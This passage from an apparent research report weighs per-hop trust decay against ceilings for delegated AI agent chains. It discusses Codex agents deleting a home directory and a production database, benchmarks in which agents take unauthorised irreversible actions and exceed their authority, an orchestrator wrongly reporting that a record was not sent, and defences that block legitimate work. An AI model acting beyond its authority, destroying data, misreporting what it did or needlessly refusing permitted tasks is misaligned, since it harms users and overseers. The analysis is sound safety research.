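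Even then, the size of the cut in trust at each hop should depend on how the instruction was passed on. If a strong model has copied the request word for word four times and summarized it once, most of the doubt comes from the summary. A uniform cut at every hop would not account for where the summary occurred or how good it was.

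## Does a longer chain leave nobody accountable?

Even if an instruction is passed along without tampering or lost detail, it can be hard to say afterwards who decided on the resulting action. Suppose the patch in the bug-fix example breaks the software of thousands of customers. The release agent published it because the tester asked, the tester asked because the fix had passed its tests, and the principal had only asked for a working patch. Some people argue that every handoff makes it harder to say who was accountable, so each later agent should have less latitude.

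The argument that a longer chain leaves nobody accountable combines three claims: that each handoff makes it harder to find out who asked for what, that agents sharing a decision each leave the thinking to the others, and that nobody can tell who should pay for the harm. A company with perfect records could still have the last two problems, because a complete log might show six agents passing along a bad patch that none of them had examined.

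### Can anyone trace the request?

Companies already keep logs of which account did what to which file, and tracing software can record which step triggered which. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that these records can't, in general, show whose request an action served. Suppose one agent is working for both a manager and an accountant, and the log shows it reading two documents and posting a summary to a shared channel. If the log has no field for the request behind each action, it looks the same whether the manager or the accountant asked for the post. The paper's own example is faulty because its two ways of dividing the actions are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

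The agent in this example has no subagents, so the record can fail even at hop 0. A longer chain makes this worse because subagents may open separate sessions in separate systems, failed steps may start new sessions, and a plain session number can't show that one grant of authority came from another.

Mishra and Sharad, of the data-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, propose putting a software gateway between the agents and their tools. It would attach an identifier to every action as it happens, showing which delegation (their word for a grant of authority to an agent) the action falls under. Each delegation would also include a reference to the one it came from. In the bug-fix chain, the release agent would publish under the sixth delegation, and five lookups would lead back to the principal's request. An investigator could also start from the request and list everything any agent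 did because of it. Fifty hops would take fifty lookups, so length alone would hardly matter for tracing.

The proposed record needs only four kinds of action: read, write, share and invoke. Deletion is optional, though a company investigating a lost database would want it recorded. The record is also meant to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose record is missing.

Under the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, the record would show what authority the agent claimed, under what conditions, and where in the chain the decision to act was made. This could reveal the handoff where an agent claimed authority it didn't have. The draft calls for building in tracing from the start, since a company can't reliably reconstruct the chain later from whatever its systems happened to save.

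A record is weak evidence if the party it incriminates can edit it. A digital signature helps because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and any later change to the signed entry invalidates it. If every caller signs its handoffs, the caller's operator can't credibly deny them. But the signature proves only which key signed the entry. If an attacker has taken over the module lead, the attacker's orders will carry valid signatures too. Mishra and Sharad accept this limit. Their record would show what a hijacked agent did and at whose request, but not whether the cause was malice, manipulation or error.

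### Do agents leave the judgement to others?

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that someone carries out without thinking them over. They argue that a language model's zone covers whatever its safety training and system instructions don't rule out. A slightly mistaken or harmful request can therefore pass through many agents in a long chain, with each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

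A longer chain also has more agents that might object. Suppose a single agent would question a bad request 30 per cent of the time. If six agents each did so independently, at least one would object 88 per cent of the time. The six would do worse than the single agent only if each objected less than about 5.8 per cent of the time, so sharing responsibility would have to make each agent much less likely to object before length did harm. Their objections may not be independent, though, because agents running the same model may well miss the same problem, as they do with attacks. Tomašev and colleagues argue from how people behave in organisations and don't measure how often agents object.

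Decay wouldn't make an agent late in the chain more likely to question a request, and could make it less likely to. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so large that junior staff don't speak up. They suggest that a subagent may be similarly reluctant to challenge its caller, because models tend to please and follow instructions. Decay would create a difference in authority at every handoff. A lower latitude score might make a language model more deferential, but this is a guess, since the evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals.

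One proposed remedy is to build agents that can recognise when a request is technically allowed but ambiguous in context, and then challenge the caller or ask a person. This would help at any hop, but it depends on the model's judgement.

### Who answers for the harm?

According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, automated systems don't create authority but only use authority that came from a person or organisation. If so, responsibility should also rest with a person or organisation, however many agents come between. Surapani and colleagues make the operator responsible for running the agents. One company might operate all six agents in the bug-fix chain, and if it added four more, there would be no additional party to sue.

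Tomašev and colleagues are less reassuring. They argue that authority and responsibility go together in human organisations, but that existing rules for AI agents have no satisfactory way to assign liability. Hidden handoffs also make it hard to tell incompetence from malice. They recommend agreeing on a contract before work starts that specifies what the subagent must deliver, how someone will verify it, how often it reports, and the penalties for failure. The contract would also protect the subagent's side, for example with compensation if the caller cancels.

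They would also have a caller delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and split any other task until each part can be verified. If the splitting adds hops, reducing trust at every hop would give agents less latitude even though their work had become easier to check.

Tomašev and colleagues do want tighter limits on actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company. They say these need stricter "liability firebreaks" and steeper authority gradients than actions such as drafting an email. Judging by the name, a firebreak is a point in the chain that responsibility can't pass without someone accepting it. But the need for one depends on the kind of action rather than the hop, so deleting a database would need a firebreak even at hop 1, while drafting an email wouldn't even at hop 10.

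### The Codex deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted files it should have left alone. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, reported losing nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Slashdot wrote that days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his production database.

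Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave OpenAI's explanation in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The deletions happened most often when Codex ran in full access mode without a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, and without a protection called auto review. The model tried to point $HOME, the setting for the location of the user's home directory, to a temporary directory. It then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory itself. This doesn't obviously explain the loss of the database, which Vaughan attributes to "destructive integration tests" that the model decided to run.

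Sottiaux's post, as Willison quotes it, doesn't mention a subagent. If a first agent had passed the cleanup to a subagent, which then deleted the home directory, the user would be answerable for the original request and perhaps for turning on full access. The first agent would have handed over access to the whole disk for a job that needed one directory, and the subagent would have deleted the wrong one. Neither agent can compensate anyone, so any compensation would have to come from the user or OpenAI, which made both the model and Codex. An investigator would have one more step to trace, but the extra hop wouldn't add anyone who could be held responsible.

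How much responsibility the user bears depends on the access setting. Techzine describes full access as inherently risky but says that users wouldn't expect the deletions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said they shouldn't happen even in that mode. Some users may not have chosen full access. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that OpenAI later removed one way that full access could be turned on unintentionally. A record of who or what turned it on would therefore help settle a dispute, provided the record was stored outside the deleted directory.

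If Sottiaux's explanation is right, neither rule would have reliably prevented the deletion. If the first agent deleted the files, there was no handoff, so neither rule would have applied. If a subagent deleted them, the ceiling would have let its caller pass on full access. Decay with d at 0.9 would have left the subagent with a score of 0.9, enough to delete files unless deletion required a higher score. Any threshold high enough to protect the home directory would also have stopped the subagent from clearing temporary files, because a single latitude score doesn't distinguish between directories.

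A narrower grant, which the ceiling permits, could have prevented the loss by letting the subagent delete files only inside the project directory. Software outside the model would have to enforce that limit, because telling a model to spare the home directory does little good if it mistakes that directory for a temporary one. OpenAI's fix was similar. According to Renascence, Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before carrying it out, which helps at any hop.

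### Can less latitude make up for a missing record?

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented systems reliably do all three. Reducing trust at each hop affects only the limit on what an agent may do. In the bug-fix chain, the choice between shrinking trust and only preventing its growth determines whether the release agent can publish, but anyone trying to trace that decision depends on the record.

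| | Can the patch go out? | Can someone trace who asked for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, signed record | Yes | Yes |
| Ceiling, no record | Yes | No |
| Decay, signed record | No | Yes |
| Decay, no record | No | No |

In the last row, the release agent can still do anything that needs a latitude of 0.59 or less, and nobody can trace those actions either. Reducing latitude doesn't make up for a missing record, but keeping a signed record makes the chain traceable without reducing what any agent may do.

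A record only helps after the harm. Knowing exactly which agent deleted Shumer's files wouldn't bring them back. That is a good reason to check any irreversible action beforehand, including one by the first agent in the chain. A defender of decay could use this to argue for trusting later agents less, but decay doesn't reduce the first agent's latitude.

Decay does limit unexplained harm when a record is missing, but a missing record may call for a much harsher response. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft says a system should refuse any action whose authorisation it can't verify. On that view, an agent at hop 5 with no record of its authority should have a latitude of 0 for that action, and an agent with a complete record doesn't need its latitude cut to 0.59.

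### Chains that cross organisations

The case for decay is strongest when a chain runs through several companies with no shared record. Suppose a customer asks a travel agency's agent for a refund. That agent asks a booking company's agent, which asks a payment company's agent to send the money. The payment company never sees the customer's request. If the refund turns out to be wrong, the payment company has to ask the booking company who requested it, and the booking company has to ask the travel agency. Any of them may have deleted its records, or may refuse to share them because they contain other customers' details.

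Here length does make accountability harder, and the effect can be calculated. Let t be the chance that a company kept its record and will produce it, and b the number of companies that the payment company must trace the request through. If these chances are independent, it can trace the request with probability tᵇ. Assume that it recovers its loss if it can trace the request and bears the loss if it can't. With q as the chance that the request is wrong, and B and H as the benefit and harm to the payment company of acting, acting is worth on average:

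(1 − q) × B − q × (1 − tᵇ) × H

Suppose q is 0.05, B is 1, H is 30 and t is 0.8. The table shows the result for different numbers of companies.

| Companies to trace through | Chance of tracing the request | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 33% | −0.06 |

The payment company should act on a request that came through four companies and refuse one that came through five, even though the second is no more likely to be wrong. This is a form of decay that depends on the number of companies rather than hops, so ten more agents inside the booking company wouldn't change the result. The calculation covers only the payment company's interests, and recovering the money just shifts the loss to another company.

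Companies can often avoid the problem by agreeing on what to send. Under the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, the terms of a delegation should travel with it when it passes from one system to another. If the refund request arrived with a signed entry from each company, the payment company wouldn't have to ask for their records later. Privacy is an obstacle, but Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could report on a task's progress with the private details removed. A similar service could confirm that the customer asked for a refund without revealing the rest of the travel agency's log.

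Without such an agreement, the payment company has good reason to allow less, but it can't apply per-hop decay properly unless it has a trustworthy count of the hops. It can still set a fixed, lower limit for every outside request that lacks a record it can check.

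## What does decay cost long pipelines that are working properly?

Per-hop decay applies to every chain, even one that no attacker has touched and whose agents relay the request accurately and keep a complete record. It hampers the agents at the end of such a chain most. In a typical hierarchy, the agents at the top plan and hand out work, and the agents at the bottom use the tools. Decay therefore leaves the most latitude to the agents that plan and the least to those that have to act.

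Suppose an orchestrator calls two supervisors, each of them calls two more, and each of those calls two workers. That makes 15 agents, with eight workers at hop 3. If d is 0.9 and every caller passes on all the latitude it can, each worker has a latitude of 0.73. In total, decay removes 3.13 of the 15 units of latitude that the ceiling would allow. The orchestrator loses nothing, and the workers, which are 53 per cent of the agents, account for 69 per cent of the loss.

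Decay also forces the designer to give the orchestrator extra latitude, even if it only plans, and anyone who takes over the orchestrator gets that latitude too. If a worker at hop n needs latitude m, the orchestrator needs at least m / dⁿ. For an action that needs 0.6 at hop 3, the orchestrator needs 0.82, compared with 0.6 under the ceiling. For the same action at hop 5, the release agent's position in the bug-fix example, it would need 1.02, which is above the scale's maximum.

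### Six hundred tasks without an attacker

In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well teams of agents respect a user's limits when nobody is attacking them. They wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain actions until the user approves them. In one, the agents check pending supplier payments and draft a batch for approval, but they mustn't issue a payment, email a supplier or post to the ledger, though they have the tools to do all three. The average task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99 per cent of the reserved actions are irreversible.

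The researchers gave the tasks to nine arrangements of agents. One was a single agent. Three were groups of two, four or eight peers that could hand work to one another, and three were hierarchies with one, two or three levels of supervisors above the workers. The last two were the four-peer group and the two-level hierarchy again, but with a specialised role for each agent.

Xu and colleagues repeated this with six model configurations. Five used the same model for every agent, and the sixth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the lead agent and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano for the others. They count 90,000 runs in all, with and without defences. But their percentages and token totals for the all-Sol teams fit 200 tasks per arrangement, not 600, so the true number is probably nearer 80,000.

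The table shows averages for the five single-model configurations without any defence.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

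Going from one level to three raised completion by 4.6 points (before rounding) and increased the share of tasks with an unauthorised action from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent. The third level accounted for 8.1 points of that increase but added almost nothing to completion.

In this table, workers deeper in a hierarchy overstepped more often, which a defender of decay could cite as evidence. But the number of handoffs can't be the whole explanation. Peers overstepped in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, though they could hand work to one another up to six times in a run, twice the number of hops between the orchestrator and the deepest worker.

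Tool calls also rose from about 15 per run with one level to 69 with three, and the agents used five times as many tokens. Reserved actions rose from roughly 5 to 11 per 1,000 tool calls. Total reserved actions therefore grew about tenfold, because the agents made 4.6 times as many calls and took reserved actions at 2.3 times the rate. Xu and colleagues warn that depth, handoffs and tool calls all grew together, so their results can't isolate the effect of depth.

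### Where the restrictions went missing

A judging model read the messages in each run and looked for handoffs that weakened or dropped the user's restriction before an agent acted. It traced 88 per cent of these losses to the first handoff, and 72 per cent in the three-level hierarchies, where a restriction could also disappear later. Three-quarters of the recorded losses came from the two configurations that Sol led, so the overall figure mostly reflects how Sol delegates. However, the first handoff was also the most common place for losses under every other model. With d at 0.9, decay would cut latitude by 10 per cent at the first handoff, where most losses happen, and by 27 per cent by the third.

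In one run, the user wanted a child's immunisation record ready for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The orchestrator told two supervisors not to send the record. One forwarded an empty message to its two workers, and both sent the record. The other supervisor, which still had the restriction, stopped at the draft and asked the user. The orchestrator then reported that nothing had gone to the school.

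Decay would have left the two workers with a trust of 0.81, which would have stopped them only if sending the record required more than that. In that case, they couldn't have sent it even after the nurse approved it.

Lost restrictions don't explain most of the violations, though. In three-level hierarchies running Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents took an unauthorised action in 23.0 per cent of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.0 per cent. Nearly all of those agents overstepped a limit that had reached them. With Sol, restrictions went missing in 44.7 per cent of multi-agent runs, but agents took unauthorised actions in only 0.6 per cent.

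The choice of worker model made a large difference. Across the four hierarchies, teams running Sol throughout overstepped in 1.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 24.9 per cent for teams in which Sol managed Nano workers. Decay would give Sol and Nano workers at the same hop the same latitude.

### A ceiling that behaved like decay

Xu and colleagues then tested two defences that begin the same way. Before each run, a separate model reads the request and the list of tools and writes one rule per tool. Each rule sets what an agent may do with the tool, and whether it may do so immediately, only after the user approves, or never. Software checks every call against these rules and allows it, refuses it or asks the user to confirm.

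With re-anchoring, the software always consults the original rules, which it keeps outside the chain. With the carried policy, each handoff produces a new set of rules for the agent below. A model keeps or tightens each rule based on the caller's rules, the subtask and the subagent's role, and fixed code discards any attempt to loosen one. The carried policy therefore applies a non-increasing ceiling to rules instead of a number.

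The table gives the percentage of tasks the teams completed and the percentage in which they took an unauthorised action, averaged over all eight multi-agent arrangements.

| Models | Completed, no defence | Completed, carried policy | Completed, re-anchoring | Unauthorised, no defence | Unauthorised, carried policy | Unauthorised, re-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0 | 87.5 | 94.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
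| Qwen3.7 Plus | 94.9 | 65.6 | 93.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 90.1 | 85.1 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5 | 73.1 | 80.4 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7 | 86.7 | 93.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Sol leading Nano | 94.2 | 57.9 | 89.7 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The carried policy stopped almost every unauthorised action. Xu and colleagues write that it eliminated them, but 0.2 per cent remained with Gemini in their detailed results. The policy also blocked legitimate work. Depending on the models, it refused 7.1 to 54.5 per cent of the calls the task required, and completion fell by 5.0 to 36.3 points. Re-anchoring refused at most 3.5 per cent of required calls and never changed completion by more than 4.5 points. It added 7 to 19 per cent to the agents' token use, compared with 16 to 42 per cent for the carried policy.

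All the extra refusals came from narrowing that the ceiling permitted but did not require. If every caller had passed on its rules unchanged, each worker would have had the original rules, and the two defences would have given the same verdicts. The model that narrowed the rules was given only one subtask and one role, not the user's request, so it could easily remove a permission that an agent two hops further down would need, and no later agent could restore it.

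A decay factor would have the same weakness, because the designer chooses it before the task exists. It might do less harm, though, since with d at 0.95 a worker at hop 3 would have 0.86, which could be enough for every required call in these tasks. The drop of 36.3 points shows how much work a team can lose when each handoff removes authority without anyone knowing what later agents will need. It isn't an estimate of the effect of decay, because Xu and colleagues didn't test a fixed factor.

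That is also a problem for the ceiling. Here the narrowing was often badly wrong, which weakens the usual argument for leaving it to the caller's discretion, that the caller knows the task. A ceiling preserves useful latitude only if callers leave most of it in place, or if someone who can see the whole job sets the limits.

Decay might have done more harm in a pipeline where fewer agents attempted each step. If each of a task's four or so required steps got only one attempt, and the software refused 54.5 per cent of attempts independently, the team would finish about 4 per cent of its tasks. The Qwen teams still completed 65.6 per cent, presumably in part because several agents often attempted the same step. The bug-fix chain has only one release agent, so if its call fails, no other agent will publish the patch.

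### What the benchmark leaves open

MasDrift had no live users, so a program approved every confirmation request. Most violations that remained under re-anchoring were therefore reserved actions that the software had flagged and this program had approved. Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the program had refused every request. Unauthorised actions fell to at most 0.1 per cent of tasks in every configuration. Completion fell by at most another 1.1 points in five configurations and by another 5.8 points with Sol, which had asked for confirmation of more of the required calls. The agents had no chance to try another approach after a refusal, so a real user's refusals might reduce completion less.

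The required steps were also preparatory, such as reading records and drafting documents. A rule banning every irreversible action would have scored well on this benchmark, but it would have stopped the release agent in the bug-fix example from doing its job. The benchmark therefore can't show how much decay would interfere when a user has authorised a consequential action and an agent deep in the chain has to take it.

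The tasks were in English and set in simulated workplaces, and each combination of task and team ran only once. The tasks didn't cover coding agents, although Xu and colleagues open their paper with the Codex deletions of July 2026 and attribute Shumer's lost files to a subagent.

### The cost of never trusting a colleague

Decay cuts trust equally for an agent with a long record of good work and one that nobody has tried. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested what happens when members of a team don't adjust their trust to their colleagues' records.

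Four agents played a survival game in which each knew the answer to one of four puzzles. To escape, one agent had to volunteer a password made of all four answers. An agent could spend a coin to check another's puzzle for itself. A wrong password killed the agent that volunteered it, but if nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable.

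When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models learned to check much less. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 4.9 checks per game without memory of earlier games and 1.3 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

Flash had the lowest score in all six scenarios, including those in which the scripted agent failed repeatedly. In the scenarios with failures, its agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1, which had the highest score in every scenario. Ninety-nine per cent of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy when delay does harm.

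The game was built to punish delay, and each model had only five or ten runs per scenario. Flash may also have lost partly because it is a weaker model. Checking less seems to have helped whether or not a model learned to trust. GPT-5.4 mini formed little trust, but it had never checked much, and it scored higher than both Claude models when the scripted agent was reliable. Trusting quickly also led to errors. About a third of GPT-5.1's deaths came from wrong passwords, the highest share of any model.

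Some models focused more of their checks on the agent that had failed. After one failure by the scripted agent, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at that agent's puzzle, up from 7 per cent in games without a history. The two Claude models instead checked the whole team more. Like the Claude models' response, decay affects every agent, but it applies before any has failed and doesn't ease when all have done well.

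The agents in this game were peers who chose how much to check, whereas an agent with too little latitude has to stop or ask for help. If the last agent in a pipeline stops, the pipeline has the same problem as a team in which nobody volunteers.

### More requests, less attention

A blocked agent can ask a person for permission, but this keeps a pipeline moving only if the person reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), repeated prompts cause friction when a task takes dozens of actions, and users "sometimes tune them out". Anthropic responded with Plan Mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, which lets the user review and approve a whole plan before work begins.

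The three-level hierarchies in MasDrift made about 69 tool calls per task. Re-anchoring asked for confirmation on 1.1 to 2.7 per cent of calls, depending on the models, so a user would see one or two requests per task. If decay left the workers without enough latitude for half their calls, the user would see about 34. If users read 95 per cent of requests when there is one and half when there are 34, a harmful action that reached the user would be ten times as likely to go unnoticed with decay.

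Even a half-read request offers some protection, and if a ceiling is the only check, a person might never see a harmful action. So fatigue is a reason to avoid decay mainly when the alternative is a few well-chosen requests. As with liability firebreaks, these are better chosen by the kind of action than by the agent's depth.

A tired user may also grant more than the ceiling would have allowed. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, permission requests from background subagents appear in the user's main session with the subagent's name. An answer that lasts beyond that one call, such as permission for the rest of the session, applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. So a user who wants to stop interruptions from one subagent at hop 3 can end up giving the same permission to every agent in the session.

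### How builders may respond

Builders who run into a decay limit can also restructure the chain. In the bug-fix example, merging the tester and the release agent would remove the one hop that keeps the patch from going out.

Merging agents loses some of the benefits of separating them. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, splitting a job into phases such as design, implementation and testing lets each subagent concentrate on its phase without noise from the others. Anthropic also recommends having an independent subagent check code before anyone commits it, because it can catch problems that an agent familiar with the code might miss. If a builder merges the coder with the tester to save a hop, the agent that wrote the patch also approves it.

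In MasDrift, a single agent overstepped in only 0.4 per cent of tasks, though it completed 85.1 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for a two-level hierarchy. On that evidence, a defender of decay could welcome merging agents into one. But a single agent looks much less safe in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent asked only to draft a follow-up email could also search a manager's mailbox for useful details. No agent delegated to another in the main test, yet the more capable models exceeded their authority in 43 to 61 per cent of runs.

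Cao and colleagues designed and selected the tasks to tempt agents, so those rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The limits were also less explicit than in MasDrift, where the user had stated which actions to hold back. But nearly all the overstepping happened at hop 0, where decay has no effect, and in 86 per cent of the tasks a model finished the job within its limits at least once.

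Cao and colleagues also found that a low rate of overstepping can mean that a model does little work. Llama 4 Maverick exceeded its authority in only 2.9 per cent of runs, but completed just 27 per cent of its tasks. A company that tested decay only by counting violations could be misled in the same way, because a rule that stops agents from working also stops them from overstepping.

Builders could instead flatten the hierarchy by having the orchestrator call every agent directly, so that each is at hop 1 with a latitude of 0.9. MasDrift gives some support for flatter teams whether or not trust decays. Teams with one level of supervisors used a fifth as many tokens as teams with three, and their agents overstepped about a seventh as often, but their completion was 4.6 points lower. If decay pushed builders towards flatter teams, that would be a benefit, though a depth limit would have the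 same effect without restricting what any agent can do.

The drawback of flattening a chain is that the orchestrator has to read every agent's report. Anthropic recommends nested subagents for work such as a code review in which the reviewer calls a separate verifier for each finding, so that the main conversation receives only one summary.

Flattening can also hide a long chain instead of shortening it. In the travel example, the hotel agent's text reaches the transfer agent through the orchestrator. When Claude Code runs subagents in sequence, each one returns its results to the main agent, which passes the relevant parts to the next. A builder could therefore avoid most of the decay by rearranging the calls, without reducing the number of agents that could mislead the last one.

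OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, as in the bug-fix chain, while Anthropic considers sequential stages with clear handoffs a reason to use subagents. If OpenAI is right, many long chains shouldn't exist, and decay would do little harm by discouraging them. But it would also restrict the long chains that have a good reason to exist.

### How deep current products let chains go

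The latitude lost to decay depends on how many hops real chains have, and product limits set the maximum. The table shows the default depth limit in three products and the latitude an agent at that depth would have if d were 0.9.

| Product | Default limit below the main agent | Can users change it? | Latitude at the limit, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 levels | Yes | 0.73 |
| OpenClaw | 5 levels | Yes, from 1 to 5 | 0.59 |
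| OpenAI's multi-agent beta | None | Not applicable | No minimum |

With a d of 0.9, agents at every depth that Claude Code permits by default could still take an action that needs trust of 0.6. Decay would block only actions that need more than 0.73, which would probably include the most consequential ones. With a d of 0.8, an agent at the third level would have 0.51 and could not take any action that needs 0.6. At OpenClaw's default depth limit, even a d of 0.9 would leave an agent just short of 0.6, as it does the release agent.

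These limits restrict delegation more than action. A Claude Code subagent at the limit normally loses the tool for creating subagents and does the work itself. OpenClaw removes only the tools for creating and managing agents. In both products, an agent at the deepest level can still edit a file or run a command if its other permissions allow it.

Claude Code also withholds a short list of tools from all subagents and gives background subagents fewer tools still. Apart from the tool for creating subagents, these restrictions don't depend on depth, so a third-level subagent need not have fewer tools than a first-level one.

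Products also limit how many agents can work at once. OpenAI recommends its default of three active subagents for most workloads, and Claude Code allows 20 by default. These caps control cost and congestion. A chain can grow deeper without exceeding them, because a caller can hand over its task and wait.

A depth limit doesn't show how long chains usually are. If most chains stop after one or two hops, a decay factor d of 0.9 would leave the last agent in those chains with at least 0.81 of the original trust, so the rule would rarely block ordinary work. It would also take away little of the freedom an attacker could use.

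## Can a rule keep the ceiling and still respond to risk?

Decay makes every long chain more cautious, even when nothing is wrong. Several designs from 2026 instead keep the non-increasing ceiling and add a control for a particular danger, such as a budget for irreversible actions, an alarm about one agent, or a comparison with the principal's request. Each control addresses only part of the case for decay, so the choice depends on which danger worries the designer most.

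### Budgets that run down

*Bounded Agents* limits each agent to the overlap of its caller's scope and its own role. It also gives the whole chain six budgets, which software outside the models sets at the start and no agent can raise. These budgets limit the number of hops, the total damage the chain's actions could do (the "blast radius"), the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combining of actions across domains, and the computing cost.

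Irreversible effects caused by the agents above a subagent count against its budget. If the budget allows two irreversible bank transfers and the caller has made one, the agents below can make only one more. This answers the argument from compromise, because an attacker who takes over an agent can use only what is left of the budget. A chain that has only read files keeps its whole budget for irreversible effects however many hops it has, whereas decay would reduce what it may do at every hop.

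One of the six budgets does decay by default, though. The blast-radius ceiling falls to 0.7 of its previous value at every hop. The software compares it with a score for each resource:

blast = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each part runs from 0 to 1. In the paper's illustrations, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72, an external email 0.78 and a production database 0.88. If the orchestrator starts with a ceiling of 1, the first subagent has a ceiling of 0.70 and can access only the calendar entry of these four. An agent at hop 5 has a ceiling of 0.17, which is still enough for the calendar entry.

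Suppose publishing the patch scores 0.7. The release agent could publish it only if the orchestrator started with a ceiling of about 4.2, which would be enough for the orchestrator to publish five patches itself. The proof that a subagent can never do more damage than its caller also holds if the budget stays level. None of the experiments compares a decay factor of 0.7 with a level budget, so the default is a cautious design choice and isn't evidence that budgets should decay.

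The evidence on chains comes from 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight hops. The software correctly allowed the action in 23 of them and refused it in 76, for reasons such as an expired grant or an exhausted budget. This shows that the code follows its rules, but not how often the rules would obstruct real work in a long chain. The larger benchmarks, including the one that measured lost task completion, didn't involve delegation across several hops.

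### A limit on hops

Ibrahim and Li instead base authority on a live graph of who has delegated to whom. An agent may use a resource only if a chain of valid delegations leads back to a user who may use that resource and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. An agent that reads an instruction in a document to push code to production still can't do so unless someone has separately delegated that power to it.

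A depth limit is optional. To enforce a limit of K hops, the system would keep a separate list of the agents that the user's first agent can reach in each number of hops from zero to K, and ignore all others. This caps the number of handoffs at which anything can go wrong, including lost details and missing records. With a 1 per cent chance of corruption at each handoff, a limit of three keeps the total below 3 per cent. But the limit doesn't account for how careful the agents are, so it would allow a chain of three careless agents and forbid a chain of four careful ones.

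Ibrahim and Li left the depth limit out of their core model and didn't test it. They proved that an agent can have access only through a valid chain from an entitled user. They also measured how long these checks took on artificial data, using chains that extended at most two hops beyond the user's first agent. In the largest case, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. These results show that checking a whole chain on every request is fast, but they don't show that limiting its depth prevents harm.

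Tripathi and colleagues also combine a ceiling with a maximum depth. Within that depth, a longer chain does not by itself make the policy stricter, because combining a policy with an identical one produces the same policy.

### Restrictions that follow events

A depth limit can't respond to what happens while the chain is running. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a rule that can, by separating the authority an agent has received from the part it may use now. In simplified form:

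E = D ∩ C ∩ K

D is the set of operations that callers have delegated to the agent. C is the set that the current mode of its branch of the chain allows, and K is the set that the operator's policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and any relevant agents above it. E is the set of operations in all three. Since E is always part of D, no event can give an agent more than its callers delegated.

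Suppose a monitor reports that the module lead has read a web page containing hidden instructions. If the policy requires a sound module lead for publishing but not for reading code, the release agent would keep its credentials and could still read code, but it couldn't publish. It could publish again if the operator's software later accepted a report that the module lead was sound. Decay would restrict the release agent before anything had gone wrong, and such a report wouldn't lift the restriction.

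Restrictions can also apply up the chain. If the tester reads something malicious, the system can reassess the coder's work on that branch without restricting the coder's unrelated tasks. It can also put the branch in "jail" mode, which might allow agents to read diagnostic files but not write or delegate. This addresses attacks that use a subagent's reports to reach the agents above it, which neither the ceiling nor decay does much to stop. It also closes the gap in Microsoft's rule, where a child keeps its ceiling after its parent's score falls.

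Khan and Syed derive five properties from their definitions and work through six cases by hand, such as a write request when an upstream agent's record is missing. They ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that only a direct comparison could show whether their system does better than a well-configured alternative.

Much depends on the monitor, which their design leaves to others. Suppose each handoff has a 1 per cent chance of corruption and the monitor catches 80 per cent of compromises in time. The risk at hop 5 then falls from 4.9 to about 1 per cent, the same as at hop 1 without a monitor. But if the monitor misses a compromise, the compromised agent and those below it keep all their authority.

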